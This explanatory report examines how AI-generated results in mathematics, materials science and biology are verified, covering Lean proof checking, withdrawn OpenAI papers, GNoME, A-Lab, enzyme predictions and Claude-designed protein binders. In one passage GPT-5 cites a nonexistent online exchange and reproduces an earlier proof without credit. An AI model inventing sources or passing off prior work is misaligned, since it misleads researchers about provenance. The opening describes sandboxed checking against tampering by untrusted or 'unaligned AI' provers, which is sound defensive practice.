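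A tool called comparator guards against this. Somebody first writes the theorem statement, called the challenge, on a computer that has had no contact with the untrusted code. According to the Lean reference manual, comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which code cannot reach the rest of the machine, and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it checks the term with the kernel or an external checker, or both. Comparator guarantees, according to its Lean page, that the proof establishes the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by the kernel. The manual recommends this procedure for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI" and proof competitions with large prizes.

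The comparison is useful only if the challenge states the problem correctly. If a developer both writes the challenge and runs the prover, comparator protects readers from tampering but not from an honest mistranslation. It is better for a specialist who had no part in the proof to write the challenge, or at least to read it and every definition it uses.

The amount of work this takes varies enormously. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of its theorem takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so there is little room for error. By contrast, Xena reports that a recent attempt merely to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacked the necessary definitions.

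The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Xena's post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is partly right, because if a definition had left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and no proof would have passed. However, a definition that was too broad would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, and the proof would still pass.

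Someone must also run the check. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

### What Lean had checked in OpenAI's October release

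Only some of the results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 came with formal proofs. The company's notes acknowledged that some of the others "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. *刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a wrong sign. By OpenAI's count, Lean had checked the main result of 300 of the remaining 719, or 42%. The outlet had earlier reported a figure of about 60%, which counted a whole family of related papers as formalised if even one of them was.

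Xena estimated that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code and examined what the code proved. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The corollary is itself impressive, and OpenAI never said that the code covered more. If the same 13% applied to all papers with code, Lean would have checked the main theorem in about 39% of the released papers, which is close to OpenAI's own figure.

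These percentages describe what the code is supposed to prove. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, according to a Xena post, nobody had systematically done the necessary tests, although the post gave no reason to expect failures.

The three withdrawn papers, all on the Hodge conjecture or related questions, had no formal proofs. Two of them depended on the third, which at a crucial point gave a geometric operation the sign +1 when its own convention required −1. The paper relied on a classical theorem that applies only when a certain count is zero, and with the correct sign the count is not zero. OpenAI stressed that it was withdrawing the proofs and that the statements might still be true. It withdrew the faulty paper within a day of publishing it, but the manuscript was dated September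 18, so the error had been there for nearly three weeks. 机器之心 notes that OpenAI did not say who found the error.

Lean would very probably have caught this error, because applying a theorem in Lean requires a proof of each of its conditions, and there is no proof that a nonzero count is zero. This is a better argument for formal proof than the fact that the error was in an unformalised paper. More than half of the papers were unformalised, so a single mistake could easily have been in one of them by chance. The three papers may also have lacked formal proofs because of their subject, since even stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean takes so much new code.

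OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts in the same update. One claims to prove a conjecture of the geometer Simon Donaldson, and its main theorem, which Lean had checked, did not change. But the original version also made a stronger claim in passing, without a formal proof. The revised version restricts that claim to a special case and adds an example in which the general version fails. A paper can therefore include a formally checked proof and still contain a false statement outside it.

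The same distinction matters for OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in papers dated December 4, 2026. The conjecture is, roughly, that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the standard sphere for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six manuscripts also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but readers have to rely on the written arguments for that claim.

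### The cost of refereeing

If a result has no formal proof, somebody competent has to read the argument. Journals ask referees to do this, usually without pay, and a referee who gets stuck can write to an author who understands the proof. When an AI model has written hundreds of manuscripts, there may be no such author. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the conclusions of 32 mathematicians, who held that authors should understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for them, and that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this duty.

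After the withdrawals, 419 manuscripts had no formal proof of their main result. If each needed two referees, and each referee spent 40 hours on it, the reviews would take about 33,500 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person. Forty hours would be optimistic for a 199-page paper, and in many of these subjects only a few dozen people could review the work.

Mathematicians disagree about whether they should take on this work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for the work. The objection has some merit on fairness grounds, since the company gets the publicity while volunteers do much of the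 checking, but it doesn't affect whether the theorems are true.

AI can take over part of the burden. Taylor explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formalise their own papers, and a company that can generate 722 manuscripts can presumably formalise many more of them than it has. Experts would then have to check only the statements and definitions, which are often far shorter than the proofs. For OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, a reader checking the translation had twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI had labelled those results "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

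*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. Mistakes in definitions are the obvious risk, because later theorems inherit them and a proof built on a wrong definition can pass every automatic check.

Until formal proofs cover more of the literature, referees can start with the papers that others depend on. Two other manuscripts relied on the one with the sign error, so one careful reader of that paper could have saved work for the referees of all three.

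## How are AI findings in the laboratory sciences checked?

A claim that a powder contains a new crystal, or that a protein does a particular job in a living cell, has to be tested on physical material. No program can confirm it the way the proof checker Lean can check every step of a formal proof. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a candidate answer takes almost no time or money to verify, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

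Money and robots can speed up tests, but they help less with the last problem, which is that an instrument nearly always measures something narrower than the claim. The X-ray pattern of a powder may fit several crystal structures. An enzyme can carry out a reaction in a test tube that it never carries out in a cell, and a protein that binds to its target may still be useless as a drug. Researchers have to infer the claim from the measurement, and many of the errors described below arose at that step.

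### A ladder of evidence

Evidence for a laboratory claim can be arranged as a ladder, on which each rung costs more to reach than the one before.

| Evidence | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out test data | The model has only memorised its training examples | The new cases are unlike the test cases, or the answers leaked |
| Computed prediction | The candidate conflicts with known physics or chemistry | The calculation leaves out something important |
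| One experiment by the claimant | The candidate doesn't work at all | The claimant misread the measurement or chose the best case |
| Controlled experiment by an outside laboratory | The claimant's hopes influenced the measurement, or the effect appears without the candidate too | The result was a fluke, or the comparison was too easy |
| Replication on new samples | The effect was a fluke or depended on one laboratory's conditions | The effect is real but too small or too specific to matter |
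| Use in practice | The candidate is toxic, unstable, expensive or ineffective under real conditions | Rare or slow harms |

Developers set aside held-out test data before training so they can score the model on examples it has not seen. A control is a comparison sample that lacks the candidate being tested. Without a control, researchers cannot tell whether the candidate caused the effect.

The order is approximate, since a careful calculation can be stronger evidence than a sloppy experiment. Even a careful experiment is weaker evidence than many readers suppose. In the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, fewer than half of the replications succeeded. When an AI system produces hundreds of candidates, its developers usually test only a few, and readers have to judge the rest by those.

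### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, an AI system for predicting crystals, had found 2.2 million new structures, of which it listed almost 400,000 as stable. The claim rested on machine learning combined with density functional theory, a method of estimating a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. Roughly, a crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds.

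In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the claim, drawing on decades of experience as chemists making such compounds. They read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in a public archive of GNoME structures, then drew 10 structures at random from the 384,870 in the stable list. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful.

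Some entries were chemically odd, such as a fluoride containing whole molecules of fluorine gas, a feature unknown in any such compound. A more common problem was that a familiar disordered compound could appear in the list as a new, ordered one. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two similar elements share the same positions at random. Rare-earth metals such as terbium and samarium are so alike that they will almost certainly mix when a chemist heats them together. GNoME's calculations place the two metals in separate positions because they apply to a temperature of absolute zero and leave out entropy, which favours mixing in a hot furnace.

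All 10 of the randomly drawn structures were versions of structures already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of known crystals. With a sample this small, the true share of new structures could still be as high as 26% (0.74^10 is about 0.05), or around 100,000 crystals. The 250 entries don't help with this estimate, because Cheetham and Seshadri took them from the top of the archive and were looking for faults.

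Their stronger evidence covers the whole list. Crystallographers classify crystals by symmetry, and the two most common symmetry groups in the standard catalogue account for about 16% of known structures. In GNoME's stable list, the same two groups account for about 2%, and groups with lower symmetry dominate. This is what one would expect if the calculations had placed atoms in an ordered arrangement when they really mix. About 41,700 entries, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, so few people could ever use them.

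*Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* went too far in calling the sample of 250 "mostly junk". Cheetham and Seshadri thought that most of the compositions were credible and the underlying approach sound, and they expected the list to contain some novel compounds. They objected to calling the entries materials before anyone had made them or shown a use for them. The confusion over order has also continued since GNoME. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, described it as a persistent problem and gave a compound predicted by Microsoft's MatterGen as an example.

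### A-Lab and the 41 new materials

On the day DeepMind published GNoME, a group in Berkeley published what looked like experimental support for such predictions. In its first paper on A-Lab, a robot laboratory that makes inorganic powders, the group reported that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how A-Lab made and checked its target materials, which calculations had marked as stable or nearly so. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways of making each target. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks. Other models compared the peaks with simulated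 patterns to estimate what the product contained. If the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab recorded a success. If not, another algorithm suggested a new recipe.

The procedure tested whether the target could explain the peaks. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether known materials could explain the peaks equally well. They didn't have the raw measurements, so they reconstructed the patterns from the published graphs and analysed them with the software A-Lab had used. They looked at 43 products, including two that needed human help. The A-Lab group had classed 36 of these as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one serious error in 35 of those.

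| Error | Products affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered, although a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fits the measured peaks very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The compound was already in the standard catalogue | 3 |

A well-studied mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide accounts for all the data on the product that A-Lab reported as Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which would produce extra peaks in the diffraction pattern, including one at about 21°. The measured pattern has no such peak. Chemists have long known that the two oxides mix freely, and that the spacing of the atoms shifts in proportion to the mixture's composition. The spacing is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and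 4.203 in A-Lab's sample. That puts the sample about 26% of the way towards nickel oxide, close to the 25% nickel that the recipe called for.

Five other products belonged to a family of lead-antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. In some of them, the metals scatter X-rays so similarly that diffraction could hardly detect whether they were ordered, so checking would require a second technique. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

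Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied online in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he provided more data to support the results and accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better, but said that his group had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. A formal correction took about two years. *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

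For the correction, Szymanski and colleagues also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers examined the new analysis. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and reclassified four as inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. (This is a different set of 36 from the one in the table.)

The correction settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, though some disagreement remains about what the powders contain. Szymanski and colleagues report that in all 36 cases they could fit the pattern only by including the target, but they count a partly disordered version of the target as a success. Under that rule, the most frequent error in Leeman's list no longer counts as an error. The rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a given combination of elements, but not for claiming to have found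 a new crystal. The corrected paper also reports that only 30% of the 353 recipes A-Lab tried produced their target, a lower success rate that the headline figure can obscure.

A-Lab is still running and works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (Scientific American, July 2026). The original error would not have been easier to find at a lower speed, because finding it took someone who knew the older compounds. Similarly, finding the overlooked 1996 paper on Erdős problem 124 took someone who knew the earlier work.

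### Three tests for 450 enzymes

The third case began with a high score on the first rung. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and biologists label each reaction with a four-part code. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the code from a protein's sequence. They used 22 million known enzymes and held back a tenth of them for testing. In a test on about two million of the held-out enzymes, 97% of the codes it assigned were correct.

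They then applied it to poorly understood proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* and predicted functions for 464 of them. The held-out test was a poor guide to the accuracy of these predictions, because every protein in it was a known enzyme whose function appeared at least 100 times in the data. The poorly understood proteins might have rare functions or not be enzymes at all.

Kim and colleagues tested the predictions for three proteins in test tubes. They chose the proteins at random, one from each of three broad classes of enzyme, from 179 that were likely to dissolve well according to another program. All three carried out the predicted reaction.

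By chance, one of the three was a protein called YciO, which the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied more than ten years earlier. The prediction was that YciO has the same function as a related protein, TsaC. Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, recounts that she knew at once this was wrong. *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when it has plenty of YciO, so YciO can't have the same function.

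The test-tube result may have been correct. Kim and colleagues had compared YciO's activity with published figures for an enzyme from another bacterium, and YciO's was higher. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared YciO with TsaC from *E. coli* itself under similar conditions. TsaC produced 2.8 micromoles per litre per minute and YciO 0.14 nanomoles, a 20,000-fold difference. YciO probably descends from the same ancestor as TsaC and may have kept a trace of that ancestor's activity.

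This led de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues to check 453 of the predictions one by one against databases, published experiments and the genes' neighbours in the genome.

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but the function was already in the main protein database | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing description | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and missing from the database | 3 | 0.7% |
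| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 | 26% |
| Wrong, with the same function assigned to many proteins | 126 | 28% |

The last two rows come to 245 likely errors, or 54%. The system predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. It labelled 12 proteins as the same kind of signalling enzyme, although none resembled that family and experiments had already shown that eight did something else. About 105 of the correct predictions were already in the version of the database that supplied the training data, which is leakage. Even the three in the third row had support in earlier publications that the database had missed. The verdicts are judgments, and those on the 126 repeated labels rest partly on comparisons between protein families, so a few of these labels may turn out to be right.

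Three successes could not reveal this. If a share p of the predictions is correct, three random tests all succeed with probability p³. When p is 37%, that probability is about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard, three out of three is compatible with about 285 wrong predictions in 453. The actual evidence was even weaker, because the three proteins came from a filtered group and the tests showed only what a protein can do in a tube, while the claim was about what it does in the cell. After examining the three more closely, de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues upheld one, left one uncertain and rejected the third, YciO.

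To support a claim that at least 90% of the predictions were correct, Kim and colleagues would have needed to test about 29 of them, chosen at random, without a failure. That is a lot of laboratory work, and asking an expert would have taken less. Because 54% of the predictions were contradicted, a specialist who checked five at random would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one error.

### Anthropic's protein binders

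Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) stands higher on the ladder. It describes how two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking or activating it. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran publicly available design programs, and selected 30 designs per target. People approved access requests and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific guidance after the first prompt.

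Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound to their targets. Across the campaign, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound to them. When the models worked on all their targets in one session, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's did. Anthropic says 10–15% is typical in the field.

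These results avoid several of the faults in the older cases. The firms tested every batch of designs rather than a chosen three, and Anthropic reported the failures, including that none of 90 designs bound to maltose-binding protein, a smooth molecule with few features to bind to. Anthropic also disclosed that it had left out a sixteenth target because its molecules clumped together and made the measurements inconclusive, and it has published its prompts and data. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* stressed that the company had reported the results itself. That is true, but it is less of a concern here than it was for A-Lab because outside firms made the measurements.

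The comparison with 10–15% is much weaker than the measurements. Anthropic derived that range from the overall success rate on a public website where researchers deposit designs. Other people made those designs for other targets at other times, with different tools and budgets. The choice of target alone could make a large difference, because Claude's own success rates ranged from 0% to 90% across targets. If any competent designer succeeds 40% of the time on easy targets and 5% on hard ones, a campaign in which half the targets are easy will score 22.5%, and one in which a quarter are easy will score just under 14%. Equally skilled designers could therefore show a gap similar to the one Anthropic reported.

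Nobody has shown that Claude's targets were easier than average, and some were notoriously hard. But most were standard benchmarks, so the models could consult a good deal of published work on them. The models also had more computing power than many academic groups could afford, with up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for each session with all the targets.

A fair test would include a control arm in which expert designers, or a fixed script that runs the same public programs, worked on the same targets with the same computing budget. The same laboratory would test the AI's designs and the control designs without knowing which were which. Anthropic's post describes no such control arm. It does allow a fair comparison between the two Claude models, which had the same targets and limits. But at 30 designs for each of 13 targets, each model had about 390 designs, so a gap of four percentage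 points could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, and attributes the improvement to this focus. But each target had up to 2,500 chip-hours in these runs, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the shared session, and two targets were new to this part of the study. The extra computing or the different mix of targets could explain some of the gain.

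The best comparison in the post concerns a protein called RBX1, for which Adaptyv Bio had held an open design competition. Mythos Preview succeeded with 40% of its designs and the entrants with 3.7%, but the average across everyone who enters an open competition is a low standard. It is more impressive that the model's top-ranked design beat the winner, chosen from 245 entries, because the entrants had far more chances of a lucky result than the model had with 30 designs. Both sets of designs were tested against the same target in the same laboratory, although the model may have been able to learn from work published after the entrants had finished.

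So the study is good evidence that Claude can design proteins that bind, with little human help and at a useful rate. It is weak evidence that Claude doubles the rate that experts would achieve with the same resources. Anthropic plans further measurements to confirm the hit rates, and acknowledges that binding is only the first step towards a drug. (The second experiment in the same post, in which Claude measured a compound's purity at 96.4% against a laboratory's 96.33%, involved a single sample.)

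### When AI systems choose the experiments

In the cases so far, people chose the final test, but AI scientist systems increasingly choose their own experiments and revise their plans when the results arrive. Zitnik notes that laboratories later confirmed findings from several of these systems, but says the evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

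One of the larger trials connected an OpenAI agent to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Scientific American reports that the agent looked for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. It tried more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds and reduced the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark. This comparison has the same problem as Anthropic's 10–15% figure. To learn what the agent contributed, we would want to know how much a conventional search program would have reduced the cost with the same robots and the same number of reactions.

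A search on this scale also needs the fifth rung more than a small study does. If 36,000 recipes were all equally good and random error typically shifted each measurement by 5%, the best-looking recipe would appear about 20% better than the rest by luck alone. The remedy is to make the winning recipe again several times, preferably in another laboratory, and report only the new measurements. With robots, these repeats cost very little compared with the search.

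Claims about cost are harder to check. Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, says it developed an experimental cell therapy for cancer at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort in the field. Scientific American classes this as a company case study, not an independently established benchmark. An outside laboratory could test whether the therapy works in animals, but it could not confirm the 1% figure without both projects' financial records, including what each spent on candidates that failed.

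## How can one tell whether a result was already known?

When the A-Lab researchers corrected their paper, they explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform. The philosopher Margaret Boden had long before named two kinds of newness. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody else has had it before, "so far as we know". Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl has still done something imaginative, unless an adult had been mentioning the key ideas to her in conversation. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, applied the distinction to software and classed programs that rediscovered centuries-old scientific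 laws as P-creative.

A discovery claim requires novelty to the world. If a system works out a known theorem unaided, the claim fails, but the episode is still evidence that the system can prove theorems of that difficulty. If the system copies the theorem from an obscure paper, it has shown only that it can find or remember the paper. A search of the public record can establish that the theorem was known, but it usually can't establish whether the system copied it. (Nor can it rule out that the idea came from unpublished work, such as another user's chats.)

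Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, ran into this difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5. They describe it in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside researchers. For years they had wondered how many checks an error-correcting code needs to avoid a certain family of patterns in a network of n points. GPT-5 first gave an answer of about n and cited an online exchange that had never taken place. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof that the code needs at least n/2 checks, rounded down. They then settled the question by finding, without GPT-5, a construction that needs no more than that.

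Soon afterwards they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same answer, with exactly the same proof, nearly three years earlier. Guruswami and Gopalan concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without recognising the source. That is the most likely explanation, although two people could also find the same short proof independently. When the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro in a new session what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper. They already knew of the paper by then, which may have helped them word the request, but they could have asked for a reference before asking for a proof.

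### Ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open"

The best-known case of confusing finding a published solution with solving a problem began with a useful literature search. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339 from Thomas Bloom's Erdős website, and the model found a published solution on its first attempt. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search the literature for every problem the site listed as open. It found published solutions to ten of them and partial progress on about ten others.

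According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, dropped that qualification when he wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had all been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil later deleted the post. The post had sounded plausible partly because "found solutions" can mean either proving a theorem or finding an existing proof in the literature.

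Some of the criticism also wrongly blamed the model for a false claim of novelty that people had made. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had been prompted to look for published solutions, and it supplied references that Sawhney and Sellke could check.

According to The Decoder, "open" on Bloom's site means that he personally doesn't know of a solution. Sawhney and Sellke say it means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered his problems across them, and other people's solutions are scattered just as widely. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490, which somebody had already solved in a 1976 paper. Its title,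 "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Many specialists had tried and failed to solve some of these, while others had perhaps attracted no serious attempt since Erdős wrote them down.

The claim that an AI "solved a problem listed as open" is much weaker than it sounds unless the announcement also says who had worked on the problem. The unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model settled in 2026, had been famous among specialists for decades, so a forgotten solution would have been very surprising.

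Finding old solutions is still valuable. It saves mathematicians from repeating work, and three of the searches show how hard the work can be by hand:

- Problem 515 asks about integrals along a path to infinity. A 1984 paper proves something more general in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.
- For problem 750, GPT-5 found a 1982 paper on a neighbouring question about splitting a network into two parts. It then noticed that the larger part gives a partial answer to what Erdős had asked.
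- The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the published review of that paper overlooked it. Most of the argument is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

An ordinary search engine would have struggled with all three. GPT-5 also helped a group of mathematicians who had just proved a theorem in geometry and wanted to know where it might apply. It identified their central idea as essentially one that computer scientists had studied since 2000, under another name, in work on weighing several goals at once. The group then extended its theorem to cover that use.

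Even people who know about this risk can misjudge it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a student, and his friend Liam Price obtained a proof for problem 333 from an AI model. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved autonomously before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a resolution in 1977. Barreto admitted that he had now made this mistake twice and asked the site's users to put more effort into searching the literature. By January 4, the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

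### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

Materials scientists have large databases of known crystals, so a computer can check whether a predicted crystal is new. Microsoft's team ran this check for MatterGen, its model for generating crystals, and still presented a variant of a known compound as new. The model learned from 608,000 stable materials, according to Microsoft's own account, *MatterGen*. The team synthesised one of the predicted materials, an oxide with two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, to show that the model's predictions could be made in a laboratory.

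Juelsholt traced the compound to papers from 1971 and 1972, which described an oxide with the same structure and equal numbers of tantalum and chromium atoms. The 1972 structure was in the reference set the MatterGen team used to check novelty, and the training data contained three versions of the compound. The check missed the match because of how databases describe crystals. MatterGen had predicted an ordered version of a disordered compound, a problem also seen with GNoME and A-Lab. The description of the synthesised material also differed from the 1972 one in orientation, but rotating one structure by 90 degrees puts the atoms in the same places, within measurement error.

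Juelsholt also reanalysed the team's X-ray data. Tantalum makes up 33% of the metal atoms in the predicted compound and 50% in the known one. The best fit to the sample was 43%, slightly closer to the known compound. The team's own analysis had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorted the estimate. Juelsholt cautions that his figure may also be off, since the team did not describe its instrument in enough detail, and he did not contact the team before publishing.

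Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen predicted, so Juelsholt's abstract slightly overstates the match when it calls the material identical to the old compound. But tantalum and chromium oxides mix over a wide range of proportions, so it is easy to name a composition in that range that nobody has reported. A new composition would matter if it had better properties. The team had predicted an extremely hard material, but its sample was slightly less resistant to compression than the known compound (169 gigapascals against 181). Juelsholt looked through MatterGen's other public predictions and found no other known compounds except some iron oxides that the team had flagged as probably disordered.

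A broader test suggests that the problem extends beyond one oxide. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) examined crystals from current generative models that were chemically valid and at least nearly stable. Between 81% and 92% of them were either duplicates of training examples or crystals that researchers could also find by conventional means, such as swapping elements in known structures. A crystal found by such a swap may still be previously unknown, but finding it does not require a generative model.

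### Three studies of AI research ideas

Research ideas lack the precise descriptions that theorems and crystals have, and most evaluations of such ideas rely on asking experts, or other AI models, how novel one seems.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the most careful early comparison of human and AI research ideas. Forty-nine researchers in natural-language processing wrote one idea each, and an agent built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. An AI then rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style so that reviewers could not recognise the source from the prose. Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from the AI. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference.

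The human ideas may not have been the writers' best. Most of the writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance (56% against 50%). They spent about half an hour on each review, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an earlier paper as a reason to doubt an idea's novelty. The score therefore mainly measures whether an idea looked unfamiliar to someone who had read widely in the field.

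In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to presume that each of 50 AI-written documents was plagiarised and to look for the source. Thirty-six were proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si's software, four were examples that Si's team had published, and ten were papers from The AI Scientist, an early automated research system. The experts rated each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier works.

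When an expert gave a score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors. Twelve documents (24%) still had a score of 4 or 5 after the replies. The figure is 36% if it includes cases in which they could not reach the authors. The confirmed cases included two of the four examples from Si's team. One described a "resonance graph" that corresponded to what an existing paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix.

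The instruction to presume plagiarism probably made some experts too suspicious. In four cases the source paper's authors lowered the score by two points or more, which is a good reason to contact them. A larger weakness is that the experts searched for the sources of AI documents only. Human researchers also propose things that somebody has already done, and without a set of human proposals one can't tell whether 24% is unusually high. The figure may also understate how many of the AI documents repeated existing work, because the experts ignored any paper that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

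The two studies are compatible. An expert who reads a proposal for half an hour without recognising it will reasonably call it novel, but another expert who searches for its source may find it.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones from the first study, without changing the core method. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours each running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. New reviewers, who again did not know which ideas came from AI, scored the results.

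| Average score (1–10) | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Novelty, human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

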